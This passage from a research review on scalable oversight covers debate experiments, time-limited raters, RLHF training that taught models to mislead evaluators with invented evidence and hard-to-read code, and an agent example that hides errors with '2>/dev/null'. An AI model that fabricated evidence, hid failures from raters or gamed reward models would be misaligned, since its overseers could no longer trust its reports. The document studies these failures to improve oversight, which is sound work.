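Here c₁ and c₂ are the judge's expected confidence in the debater's answer after each speech, and 7 is a constant that the researchers chose. Confidences of 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.67, and confidences of 0.9 and 0.5 give 0.94. Training therefore changes the debater much more when the two confidences are far apart than when they are close, whether or not the judge is right.

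Judge accuracy rose by 4 points as the debaters improved. Training consultants against the same judge raised their win rate from 36% to about 50% without making the judge more accurate. By the end of training, 98% of the quotes in consultants' second speeches had already appeared in their first. Arnesen and colleagues also showed the speeches to GPT-4o, which had not been fine-tuned as the first judge had. Win rates under the two judges correlated at 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants. The consultants seem to have learned what swayed the first judge in particular.

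Arnesen and colleagues checked that the fine-tuned judge was more accurate and better calibrated than the original. These checks don't show whether its probabilities moved toward 50% on the transcripts that human judges had got wrong. They had the human verdicts, the answer key and the model's probabilities, so they could have tested this with little extra work. They also trained only one judge, so they had no ensemble whose disagreement they could measure.

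### Whether the help only supplies missing quotations

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, raise an objection to all the hidden-story results. If a judge's only problem is not having the text, any procedure that supplies relevant passages will help. Debate may therefore be a good way to find quotations but do nothing for a judge who has all the evidence and can't evaluate it.

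Some of the hidden-story results support the objection. Arnesen and colleagues' judge reached 75% when two consultants argued separately and 77% in debate, so rebuttal added at most two points. One-round debates, which allow no rebuttal, did as well as two-round ones. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* also acknowledges that its results depend on verified quotes, because without them a dishonest debater could make up a different story.

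But the amount of quoted text doesn't explain the results. Human consultants quoted more per round than human debaters (402 characters against 362) and revealed more of the story on average (5.8% against 3.5%), yet their judges did ten points worse. Judges seem to benefit from evidence chosen by people on both sides of the question, which a single consultant has no reason to supply.

Experiments in which the judge sees the text are a more direct test. The 90-second experiment by Parrish and colleagues used 194 online workers to compare three conditions: the story alone, the story with quotes that human writers had selected for each answer, and the story with both quotes and written arguments. The quotes improved accuracy, but adding the arguments did not improve it further. A quarter of the workers reported distrusting the arguments.

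The writers had produced their arguments independently, so the same group added a round of rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). Judges had five minutes with the story. They were right 74.8% of the time with quotes alone, 72.8% with quotes and arguments, and 72.2% with quotes, arguments and rebuttals. None of these differences was significant.

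Judges in this experiment could also abstain. The incentives at first favored abstaining when judges were less than 60% sure, and the researchers later raised this threshold to 75%. On the first judgment with quotes alone, abstentions rose from 8% to 23%, wrong answers fell from 17.1% to 13.7%, and right answers fell from 74.8% to 63.3%. About 23% of the newly withheld answers would have been wrong, little more than the 19% error rate among the answers judges gave under the lower threshold. With arguments, about 37% of the newly withheld answers would have been wrong, compared with a 22% error rate under the lower threshold. The comparison is rough because the two thresholds applied to different rounds of judging, but the judges' doubt was a weak guide to their errors when they had only quotes. Neither of these experiments involved a reward model.

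Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used judges that were weaker models than the debaters. The tasks covered reading comprehension, mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the researchers assigned the consultant an answer at random. Random assignment makes consultancy look worse than it might be in practice, because it forces a consultant to defend an answer it would not have given. Elasky and colleagues describe the gains outside the hidden-text setting as weak or absent.

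Elasky and colleagues avoided both problems. Their judge saw the whole problem and the proposed answer. A stronger model, the proposer, wrote its best answer, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver must infer the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. Test programs or the known solution determined whether an answer was correct. The outcome measure, macro-F1, averages how well the judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge gains little by always approving.

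| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain over consultancy, in points of macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 (7.3 with simpler instructions) |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) |

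Missing text can't explain the gains in the first three rows, because the judge had the full text. So the objection doesn't hold in general, though it may explain part of the gains on QuALITY. Most of the improvement came from the critic's first message, and later rebuttals changed few verdicts.

Elasky and colleagues give two conditions for the critic to help. It must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims. The gpt-oss judge failed the second condition. Among its correct verdicts, it had checked the answer itself in 67 to 82% of cases in consultancy, but in only 16 to 31% when a critic was present. They treat the conditions as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings. A developer can test the first condition only on problems with known answers.

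In the three successful pairings, debate cut the rate at which judges approved wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. These label errors matter most for a reward model, because training on them rewards bad answers. Elasky and colleagues measured the labels but trained no model on them, so they could not report reward-model uncertainty.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

A judge who reads only selected quotes is one example of a rater with a partial view. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) formalizes the general problem. A sequence of states, s, describes what happened, and the rater sees a sequence of observations, o. The rater's belief, B(s | o), is the probability the rater gives to s after seeing o. The rater can give positive probability only to state sequences that would have produced o.

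In the paper's example, an agent installs software by typing commands, and the rater reads the log. The agent can add "2>/dev/null" to a command to discard that command's error messages. After a successful driver installation, an empty log can mean that the rest of the work succeeded, or that it failed and the agent discarded the error message. p_H is the probability the rater assigns to a hidden error.

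Suppose success is worth 2, a failure that appears in the log is worth 0, and a hidden failure is worth −1 because nobody will fix it. If the rater values a log by the expected reward of the outcomes that could have produced it, an empty log is worth 2(1 − p_H) − p_H, or 2 − 3p_H, where p_H is the probability the rater gives to a hidden failure when the log is empty. If the rater thinks hidden errors are rare and p_H is 0.1, the empty log is worth 1.7.

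The rater compares a run with a hidden failure to a run with a reported one. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward difference of 1.7 gives the hidden failure an 85% chance of winning, compared with 27% under the true rewards. A run that succeeded leaves the same empty log, so it also beats the reported failure 85% of the time, but there the label is right. A reward model trained on the logs makes the same prediction for both comparisons, with the same uncertainty of 0.62 bits. If it also saw the commands, it could distinguish the hidden failure from the success, but training on these labels would not teach it to score them differently.

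The rater can't solve this by being more suspicious. If p_H is 0.9, the empty log is worth −0.7, and raters prefer a reported failure to a real success about two times in three. Hidden failures lose, as they should, but so do real successes. If p_H is two thirds, the reward model predicts 50% for both comparisons, so its uncertainty is high for right and wrong labels alike.

Training an agent on such a reward model makes things worse. Suppose the work after the driver installation fails half the time. With p_H at 0.1, an agent that leaves errors in the log earns an average of 0.85 under the reward model, and one that always discards them earns 1.7, although their true average rewards are 1 and 0.5. The example assumes that the rater is equally suspicious of an empty log after a successful driver installation and of a log that is empty throughout, which the paper notes need not be so. The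 example is a calculation rather than an experiment, so it has no real labels for testing an ensemble.

### Users who cannot check the software they asked for

People who ask an AI system to build software from a short description also have a partial view. They may not know which details to specify, and they often can't review the code. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) studied this with requests for websites in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*. Their system breaks the project into a tree of small decisions and asks users about each in turn, instead of having them evaluate a finished site. Users pick or rank options, or reply "DontCare" or "DontKnow". The system updates the remaining questions as it goes, then writes a requirements document for the developers.

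The ground truth is a detailed requirements document that language models wrote from the features of a real website. The alignment score is the share of that document's requirements that the new document satisfies, as judged by a language model. On 37 test cases, with GPT-5 writing the documents, the question tree scored 0.670, compared with 0.503 for free conversation and 0.481 for a coding tool that asked nothing. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the question tree improved on free conversation by 54%, the paper's headline figure, and on the Gemini coding tool without any conversation by 19%.

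Most of the users were simulated by a language model, which received the full target document and instructions to act like a non-expert. Its handicap was therefore acted, whereas the judges in the hidden-story experiments really didn't have the answer. A real person may be unsure what they want or misunderstand an option, and the simulation can reproduce this only as well as the model can act it. Zhou and colleagues compared the simulator with real interactions and also ran ten cases with one hired non-expert, whose documents improved as the questions continued.

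They then trained the question-asking model with a reward equal to minus the share of users' replies that were DontCare, so that it learns to avoid questions users find irrelevant. The average alignment score rose from 0.527 to 0.536. Adding rewards from an evaluator that knew the target document raised it to 0.559.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that both kinds of reward carried over to three parts of the document left out of training. Their figures only partly support this for the reward based on users alone. The average score on those parts fell from 0.500 to 0.487 with the document writer used in training, but rose from 0.606 to 0.614 with GPT-5 as the writer.

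The user reward is a simple count, so there is no learned reward model whose uncertainty could be examined. DontKnow replies could have served as a flag, since they mark questions that users recognise as beyond them, but the reward ignores them. It also ignores whether the options users picked matched the target document.

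## Raters given three to ten minutes

A time limit is a convenient handicap because someone who could check an answer properly in half an hour may misjudge it in three minutes. The rater keeps the same skills and material, and other people can supply the ground truth by taking as long as they need. But the experimenter controls only the time limit and can't easily predict how many errors it will cause.

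### What a time limit does to labels

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) used a time limit to find questions that readers can't answer by skimming. Five people answered each question. Each had 40 seconds with the story, which they could search for keywords, and then five seconds to choose an answer. They were right 48.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options. Readers without a time limit matched the answer key 91.2% of the time, though this is slightly inflated because their own votes helped set the key. The timed readers improved from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, probably because they learned how to search, so the label gap fell from about 60% to 42% under the same time limit.

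Hurried readers' wrong answers seem to be a mixture of guesses and shared mistakes. For their 90-second experiment, Parrish and colleagues reduced each question to the correct answer and one tempting wrong one. They used a wrong answer if at least three of the five timed readers had chosen it, or if most untimed readers had named it the best distractor. In about half of the questions the same answer met both criteria, so hurried readers often choose wrong answers that careful readers recognise as tempting.

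The remaining questions suggest guessing. New workers who had 90 seconds and only the story scored 70.2% on questions where only the timed readers' choice had qualified, and 62.5% where only the untimed readers' choice had. The untimed readers' opinion therefore predicted later mistakes better than the timed readers' own mistakes did. Parrish and colleagues had no compelling explanation, but chance may be part of the reason. If five people guess at random among four options, some wrong option gets three or more votes 31% of the time, and the next reader is no more likely to choose it than any other wrong option.

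The workers also used length and quotations as shortcuts. They chose an argument's answer 1.2 percentage points more often for every ten extra words and 4.2 points more often for each extra quotation. Arguments for right and wrong answers did not differ significantly in length, so length did not help identify the right answer. Both effects are small, but a reward model could learn them from the labels.

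A limit makes raters worse only if they need more time than it allows. Half of the 90-second workers finished within 69 seconds when they had the story alone, and within a minute when they also had quotations. This may be why changing the limit between 60 and 120 seconds made little difference. Parrish and colleagues based the five-minute limit for the later experiment with rebuttals on a pilot. Three quarters of the pilot's judgments took at most 101 seconds with the first arguments and 195 seconds with the story, just under five minutes in total. The researchers meant the limit to leave adequate time, so it handicapped most judges only mildly.

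Time limits can improve labels. In *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016) had online workers judge whether documents were relevant to a topic. The workers agreed more with editors' judgments when they had a time limit, and agreed most at 25 to 30 seconds per document. A short limit may keep workers attentive on a task that needs only a quick look. It would hardly help with a 5,000-word story, but an experimenter can't assume that less time means worse labels, and so needs to have the same cases labeled with and without the limit.

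### Three rewards

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used time-limited raters to study how training affects a model's mistakes. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training a model against a reward model fitted to people's ratings. They suspected that this training teaches a model to look right to people without being right more often.

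To test this they separated three rewards. Each takes a question and an output and returns a number.

| Reward | Reading questions (QuALITY) | Programming problems (APPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 if the answer matches the key from untimed readers | 1 if the program passes all its unit tests, 34 on average |
| Human rating | Verdict of one of 35 readers, who had three minutes and the story | Verdict of one of 10 programmers, who had ten minutes and could run the code |
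| Training proxy | Score from one of two reward models | 1 if the program passes the two simplest unit tests |

Training uses a proxy because people are too slow and expensive to rate every output. Wen and colleagues expected the proxy to share the raters' weaknesses, so they expected training that raised the proxy score to raise the human rating too, even if the outputs became no more correct.

Wen and colleagues had too few human evaluations of programs to train a reward model, so they watched programmers at work in a pilot. The programmers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, with no large numbers or complicated text as input. The researchers imitated this with the two easiest tests for each problem, those that the most programs from the untrained model passed. The results of these tests had a correlation of 0.59 with the human verdicts, nearly as high as the 0.63 between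 two human verdicts on the same program. The programs' actual correctness predicted the human verdicts less well, with a correlation of 0.49.

Wen and colleagues started with 7-billion-parameter models. They taught the reading model to imitate arguments that people had written in Michael and colleagues' hidden-story debates, and the programming model to imitate correct solutions. They then trained each model to score highly on its proxy. The evaluators rated outputs from before and after this training on 250 questions per task. They never saw a question twice and didn't know which version had produced an output.

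### Approval rose and correctness hardly moved

The evaluators stated how likely each output was to be correct, and Wen and colleagues counted anything above 50% as approval. The error rate is the label gap. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved. Wen and colleagues computed it only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so that the rates before and after cover the same questions.

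| Set-up | Change in approval | Error rate before and after | False-positive rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model from debate judgments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model from general chat votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of them. After training against the debate judgments, the readers' verdicts were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing at random between the two possible verdicts.

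The approval and error rates together show which kind of mistake became more common. If the share of correct outputs stays the same, the rise in approval equals the rise in approved incorrect outputs minus the rise in rejected correct ones, and the rise in errors equals the sum of the two. In programming, approved incorrect programs grew by about 14 percentage points of all outputs, and rejected correct programs hardly changed. With the general reward model, approved incorrect answers grew by about 8 points and rejected correct ones fell by 1. With the debate judgments, they grew by about 11 and 5 points, so nearly a third of the added errors were correct answers that the readers rejected.

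Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators made more errors after the model was trained, depending on the set-up, so the higher error rates did not come from a few gullible people. The evaluators put in at least as much effort as before. The readers used the full three minutes on both versions' outputs, so the limit did constrain them. The programmers spent an average of 558 of their 600 seconds on the trained model's programs and 540 on the untrained model's, and wrote slightly more tests for the trained model's. Wen and colleagues had also dropped candidates who simply agreed with the model or were careless, keeping 35 of 45 readers and 10 of 20 programmers, so ordinary raters would probably have approved more wrong outputs.

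The comparison before and after training shows how the model's outputs changed the verdicts. But nobody rated the same outputs without a time limit, so the comparison can't show how many of the errors came from having only three or ten minutes.

Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on the ground truth and repeated the study on 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false-positive rate increased much less than with the proxies. This suggests that training on the proxies, rather than training in general, made wrong outputs more convincing.

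The evaluators' written reasons show how the outputs misled them. On the reading task, both models made up evidence, but the untrained model's inventions were sometimes irrelevant to its answer, and it occasionally argued for one option and then the other. The trained model stuck to its answer and invented better evidence, including false statistics. On the programming task, the trained model used fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which pushed the programmers to rely on their own simple tests. In one case, the untrained model's program passed 58.1% of the benchmark's tests and the trained model's passed only 32.6%. An evaluator spotted the missing condition in the untrained model's clearer program, but approved the trained model's program after it passed the three tests the evaluator had written.

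Mistakes like these are systematic because they follow from features of the output, such as confidently presented evidence or unreadable code that passes easy tests.

### What the raters' confidence was worth

The evaluators chose a confidence level of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. After the model was trained, the readers more often reported 100% confidence in wrong answers. The programmers' confidence in wrong programs rose mainly at the 75% level, perhaps because they knew the problems were hard. Wen and colleagues call these results preliminary.

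The payments make the figures harder to interpret. Readers earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 otherwise, whatever confidence they stated, so claiming certainty cost them nothing. Programmers earned the following amounts:

| Stated confidence in the verdict | Pay if right | Pay if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9 | $1 |
| 75% | $4 | $2 |
| 50% (unsure) | $2 | $2 |

A programmer with no idea whether a program works has an even chance of being right, and earns $5 on average by claiming certainty, $3 by choosing 75% and $2 by choosing 50%. The advantage of claiming certainty grows as the programmer becomes surer. The payments therefore reward overstated confidence, unlike a proper scoring rule, such as the logarithmic score in Michael and colleagues' debates, which pays best on average for stating confidence honestly. Wen and colleagues deliberately discouraged the 50% answer and warn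 against reading the levels as probabilities. Programmers who chose 75% gave up expected earnings, so their doubt was probably real, but some who chose 100% may also have had doubts.

Partway through the experiment with rebuttals, Parrish and colleagues raised the incentive to abstain because their judges stated higher confidence than expected. Before the change, judges who read arguments were confidently wrong more often than judges who had only quotations. Afterward, they were confidently wrong slightly less often than the quotation-only judges. The results of any test of confidence as an error flag therefore depend partly on how the raters were paid.

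Wen and colleagues also tried flagging errors with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations and needs no rater. Earlier researchers had deliberately trained a model to write flawed programs when a certain trigger appeared, and their probe detected those programs with an AUROC of 0.993. Wen and colleagues found that a similar probe did little better than guessing on their own model, whose errors arose in training without anyone planting them. They reported the best result from many settings, which favours the probe because choosing the best setting requires the ground truth.

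### The limit applied to the evaluators only

The raters given three to ten minutes evaluated the finished models. Their verdicts were not used in training, and the training proxies came from other sources.

One reward model for the reading task was trained on 8,525 judgments collected for *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Those judges had no time limit, but they had not read the stories. The other was trained on 38,716 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two chatbots and pick the better reply. Wen and colleagues say such feedback often comes from untrained, anonymous users who spend perhaps a minute on it. The programming proxy was a fixed rule that needed no training.

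The experiment shows that a model trained to satisfy one kind of limited judge can also mislead another kind. It can't show whether a reward model is uncertain where hurried raters go wrong, because no reward model learned from the hurried raters. Each reading set-up also had only one reward model, so there was no ensemble.

### The re-examination

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll reran the published code, intending to build on this work. They report the results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), a post in the blog track of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They reproduced the reported pattern, in which the reward model's scores rose during training while accuracy slipped. But in run after run, about 98% of the trained model's answers were the same letter, either A or B. The published model from before this training already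 chose B in 88.5% of cases.

The code turned out to shorten every story to 482 tokens (the word fragments that language models read), while the average QuALITY story has 5,159. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one still had enough information to answer the question. In 86% to 88% of the examples, it did not. GPT-4o is an imperfect judge, but it answered correctly from the full story 92% to 95% of the time.

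A model that can answer 12% to 14% of two-option questions and guesses on the rest will be right about 56% or 57% of the time at best. Training also gave the model little incentive to use the information it had. Both reading reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but never the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then repeated the experiment with the general reward model and several changes. They gave the full story to both the reward model and the model in training, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. This time, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward model's scores rose. In the original experiment, accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

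To separate these changes, they kept the newer model and the reasoning step but shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the missing text alone does not reproduce the original decline. Something about the older model or its instructions also contributed, but the researchers did not test the two separately. Access to the story accounts for most of the gain in accuracy.

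The cuts were milder in the programming task. Roughly 30% of the problem descriptions exceeded the length that the code allowed, and the model could write at most 384 tokens per program. The token limit encourages dense code, which may partly explain why the evaluators found the model's programs hard to read.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll did not repeat the human study, the programming training, or the training with the reward model from debate judgments. They had a small academic budget, and one run with full stories took eight large graphics processors about three days. They argue that the reward model from debate judgments should have the same problem, since it was not given the stories either. They accept that training on human feedback can create incentives to mislead people, and dispute only how much this experiment shows about standard practice.

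Jiaxin Wen, the first author of the original paper, told Chandna and colleagues that the reward model wasn't given the story because the judges in the earlier debate work weren't either. Those judges had other help, including verified quotations and, in the debates, an opponent to point out errors. Wen and colleagues regard the missing information and the shortened texts as part of a realistic set-up, in which people can't check every answer against a long document. They also say that popular training software often truncates texts and that many companies lack the computing power to train on long ones. The original paper mentions neither the missing information nor the truncation, as Chandna and colleagues point out, and it presents the training as standard.

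The later work gives no reason to doubt that evaluators who had the story and three minutes approved 65% to 70% of the trained models' wrong answers, but it does change the explanation. The model usually couldn't know the answer and the reward model training it couldn't check, so it learned to argue well. Ordinary training may teach this much less. We don't yet know whether it does, because nobody has shown hurried readers the 28% of answers that a model with 72% accuracy gets wrong.

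### When a handicap reaches the wrong model

Wen and colleagues meant to limit only the human raters, but the reward model and the model in training also lacked the information. Readers could not tell this from the paper.

Such a leak can distort a test of reward-model uncertainty. Suppose a model produces 100 answers, half of them correct, all with equally polished arguments. Hurried readers approve 80% of the correct answers and 60% of the wrong ones, so 40 of their labels are wrong. A reward model without the story can't tell correct answers from wrong ones, so at best it learns that readers approve 70% of all answers. Its uncertainty is then the same for every answer, and the AUROC is 0.50.

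Now suppose the reward model has the story and can tell which answers are correct. It learns the approval rates of 80% and 60%, and is less certain about the wrong answers because the readers were more divided on them. Its uncertainty now ranks the wrong labels above the right ones with an AUROC of 0.71. Disagreement with the recorded label improves even more, from 0.46 to 0.75. The labels are identical in both cases. An experimenter who didn't know the reward model lacked the story in the first case would conclude that uncertainty can't catch hurried raters' errors.

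Wen's defence has some force here, because if developers' reward models also can't check long documents, 0.50 is the realistic figure. But 0.50 is a result about reward models without the source, and the experimenter can report it as such only if they deliberately withheld the source.

Limiting the model in training causes a different distortion, because it changes the answers the raters see. A model that can't find the right answer produces more wrong ones and is rewarded for defending them well. The raters' label gap then grows even though their own handicap hasn't changed.

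Counting the model's answers would have revealed its habit of always choosing the same letter, and checking a sample of the shortened stories would have shown that most no longer contained the answer. As a safeguard, Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on the truth, and they took the resulting rise in correctness as a sign that their training code worked. But a model that can answer only one question in eight can also improve a little under such training. The right comparison is with the accuracy of a model given the whole story.

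## Small models as labelers for larger ones

A small model can label thousands of comparisons in minutes, so an experimenter can collect enough handicapped labels to train a reward model, which most of the experiments with human raters didn't attempt. The small model's mistakes come from low ability, not from a time limit or a missing text. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues introduced this design at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They used a small model supervising a large one as a present-day stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves.

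### The method and its score

The method has four steps.

1. Train a small language model on part of a dataset with the true labels. This model is the weak labeler.
2. Have the weak labeler label the rest of the dataset.
3. Train a large model, called the student, on those labels alone.
4. Train a copy of the large model on true labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling, an estimate of the best the large model can do.

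The language models all came from the GPT-4 family and had been trained only to predict text. Pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest. In most tasks the labels were probabilities. For a pair of chat assistant answers, the label was the labeler's Bradley-Terry probability that one was better, such as 0.7, so the student was trained on the labeler's confidence as well as its choice.

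The score for a student is the performance gap recovered:

Gap recovered = (student accuracy − labeler accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − labeler accuracy)

A student that is no better than its labeler scores 0, and one that matches the ceiling scores 1, or 100%. In a side experiment with images, the weak labeler was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the students were simple classifiers built on two newer models that had learned from unlabelled images.

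| Student built on | Labeler accuracy | Student accuracy | Ceiling accuracy | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 4.1 / 7.1 = 58% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 7.6 / 18.3 = 42% |

The ViT-B/8 student gained more accuracy but recovered less of the gap, because its ceiling was much higher.

Burns and colleagues repeatedly checked their methods against ground-truth labels while improving them. To limit overfitting, they left GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of this process.

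### Reward models gained least

They tried the method on three kinds of task. The results below come from plain training on the weak labels.

| Task | Gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 language classification datasets | More than 20% even with very weak labelers, often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest labelers, above 40% when labeler and student were close in size |
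| ChatGPT reward modeling | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% |

The reward-modeling task used comparisons that OpenAI had collected to train ChatGPT's reward models. The ground truth is a human rater's choice, so a label counts as wrong when it differs from that choice, and some of the choices were presumably mistaken too. Random mistakes in the test labels would not explain the low score, because they shrink the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor. Mistakes that raters share are a bigger problem. The ceiling model trains on human choices, so it can learn the raters' habits and score higher for matching them, while the student can learn at most a weak version of those habits.

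Burns and colleagues list the difference between language tasks and reward models as an open question. They measured the reward model's accuracy but did not train another model against it.

Part of the shortfall came from training too long. When the student was much larger than its labeler, its accuracy on the true labels often rose and then fell before it had finished one pass through the training comparisons. It had not yet seen any label twice, so it couldn't have been memorising individual labels. It must have been learning systematic errors, meaning patterns in the labeler's mistakes that carried over to new comparisons.

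Stopping training at the best point would have raised the recovered share of the performance gap by about 5 percentage points on reward modeling and 15 on the language tasks, but finding that point requires ground-truth labels. A developer without them can stop when the model agrees most with held-out weak labels, which captured about a third of the benefit on the language tasks.

Generative fine-tuning helped more. Before training on any labels, the student trained to predict the text of the comparisons, including both good and bad answers, with no indication of which one people preferred. This raised the recovered gap on reward modeling by 10 to 20 percentage points, measured against a ceiling model that had the same extra training. Combined with stopping at the best moment, it brought the recovered gap to 30 to 40%, about what plain training achieved on the other tasks. The last few points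 still depend on ground-truth labels, which are needed to choose the stopping point. Burns and colleagues also warn that people or stronger models may have written some of the answers, so the text could give the student help that a real developer wouldn't have.

### Which mistakes the student copies

Burns and colleagues measured how often the student gave the same answer as its labeler on test cases. Agreement was high on every kind of task and often noticeably higher than the labeler's own accuracy, which suggests copying. For example, if a labeler gets 70 of 100 two-option questions right, a student that agrees with it on more than 70 must be repeating some of its errors.

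| | Matches the labeler's 70 right answers | Copies the labeler's 30 mistakes | Agreement with the labeler | Student accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect student | 70 | 0 | 70% | 100% |
| Smaller student | 66 | 18 | 84% | 78% |
| Larger student | 67 | 12 | 79% | 85% |

Agreement can exceed 70% only if the student repeats some of the labeler's mistakes.

The larger student in the table copies fewer mistakes, as Burns and colleagues found. This surprised them, because a larger model can fit more complicated patterns and was trained to reproduce the labels. Larger students also agreed less with the labels on the chess and reward-modeling tasks. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data.

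Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) formalize this idea in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. In their account, a student beats its teacher when it can't fit the teacher's mistakes without making additional errors elsewhere. Suppose a small model misjudges a few science questions because they contain an unfamiliar word. A large model that represents those questions as ordinary chemistry would have to get other chemistry questions wrong to copy the mistakes. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) concludes from a similar theory that the most accurate labeler isn't always the best one to learn from, since a student inherits only part of a labeler's errors.

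A student's larger size therefore doesn't fully protect it from its labeler's errors. Burns and colleagues note that, with unlimited data, a student that simply fits the weak labels should imitate them perfectly and so perform no better than the weak labeler.

The student may also have learned more than its answers show. On a subset of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues used true labels to train linear classifiers on the large models' internal activations. The classifiers reached 72% accuracy on the original model and 78% on a model that had first been trained on weak labels. Training the whole model on true labels gave 82%. Training on weak labels had made the right answer easier to extract from the activations, though this method of extracting it requires true labels.

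### Rewarding the student's own answers

To reduce copying, Burns and colleagues added a second term to the training penalty. It rewards the student for being confident in its own answer, even when the label contradicts it:

Loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, labeler) + α × CE(student, student's own answer rounded to 0 or 1)

CE is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for a prediction that differs from its target. The weight α starts at 0 and grows over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. Training with this loss is equivalent to training on one blended target.

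Suppose the labeler gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.7, which rounds to 1. Plain training would pull the student toward 0.3. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so training pushes the student further from the label. With α at 0.5, the target is 0.65, and the student moves only slightly toward the label. If the student had started at 0.2, its answer would have rounded to 0, and the target at α = 0.75 would be 0.075.

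Burns and colleagues set the rounding threshold so that exactly half the examples in each training batch round up, instead of using a fixed 0.5, because they had balanced the datasets to contain equal numbers of each answer. The method therefore relies on knowing how common each answer is, and they consider this version practical only for tasks with a few possible answers.

With the smallest labeler and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It did slightly worse than plain training for smaller students and hurt results on some datasets. Most of the improvement came from the student copying fewer of the labeler's mistakes. In a few cases, the student agreed with the correct answers more often than with the labels it had trained on. For reward modeling, generative fine-tuning worked best of the methods tested.

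The loss pushes a student's predictions away from 50% whether they are right or wrong, so a mild, mistaken preference becomes a strong one. This makes predictions near 50% rarer and makes a confident prediction weaker evidence that the answer is correct.

### Errors that are easy or hard to imitate

Labels with the same accuracy can have very different effects. Burns and colleagues tested this in an appendix by building labelers whose errors they could control. They represented each question in SciQ, a set of science questions, by the internal features that a medium-sized model computed for it. A weak labeler could use only the first few features. The student could use all of them, so it could reproduce the labeler exactly by ignoring the extra ones. The labeler trained on 10,000 questions and labeled 13,000 more.

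| Labels given to the student | Result |
|---|---|
| From a labeler the student can reproduce exactly | Little improvement over the labeler, and much higher agreement with it than its accuracy |
| True labels with random flips, at the same accuracy | Accuracy well above that of the labels |
| From a reproducible labeler that used 300 features, with random flips added | Accuracy close to that of the labeler before the flips |

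In the mixed case, which is the most informative, the student removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones, as expected with ample data from the earlier example of 1,000 comparisons.

They then moved to full language models and made six sets of labels for each dataset, all with the same error rate. One set came from an ordinary weak labeler. They made the other five by flipping true labels, either at random, on the longest prompts, on the shortest prompts, on the questions where the ceiling model was least confident, or on those where it was confidently right. The gap recovered varied widely across the sets.

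When the label errors came from a real weak model, the student usually improved for a while and then began to copy them. It copied errors on long prompts much sooner, since "the label is wrong when the prompt is long" is a simple rule. With randomly flipped labels, it often kept improving until the end of training. The confidence loss reduced the late copying of a weak model's errors.

In the last test, Burns and colleagues added a sentence to every prompt stating the labeler's opinion, "I think this is correct" or "I think this is incorrect", and asked what the student thought. The student could match its labels simply by repeating that opinion. Averaged over the tasks, plain training recovered 0.2% of the gap and the confidence loss 4.6%, compared with about 20% and 80% on the original tasks. Results for the confidence loss varied widely, and it still worked reasonably well on several tasks.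 A large model that could predict a rater's opinion just as easily from ordinary text would be in the same position.

### Reward models tested on other preferences

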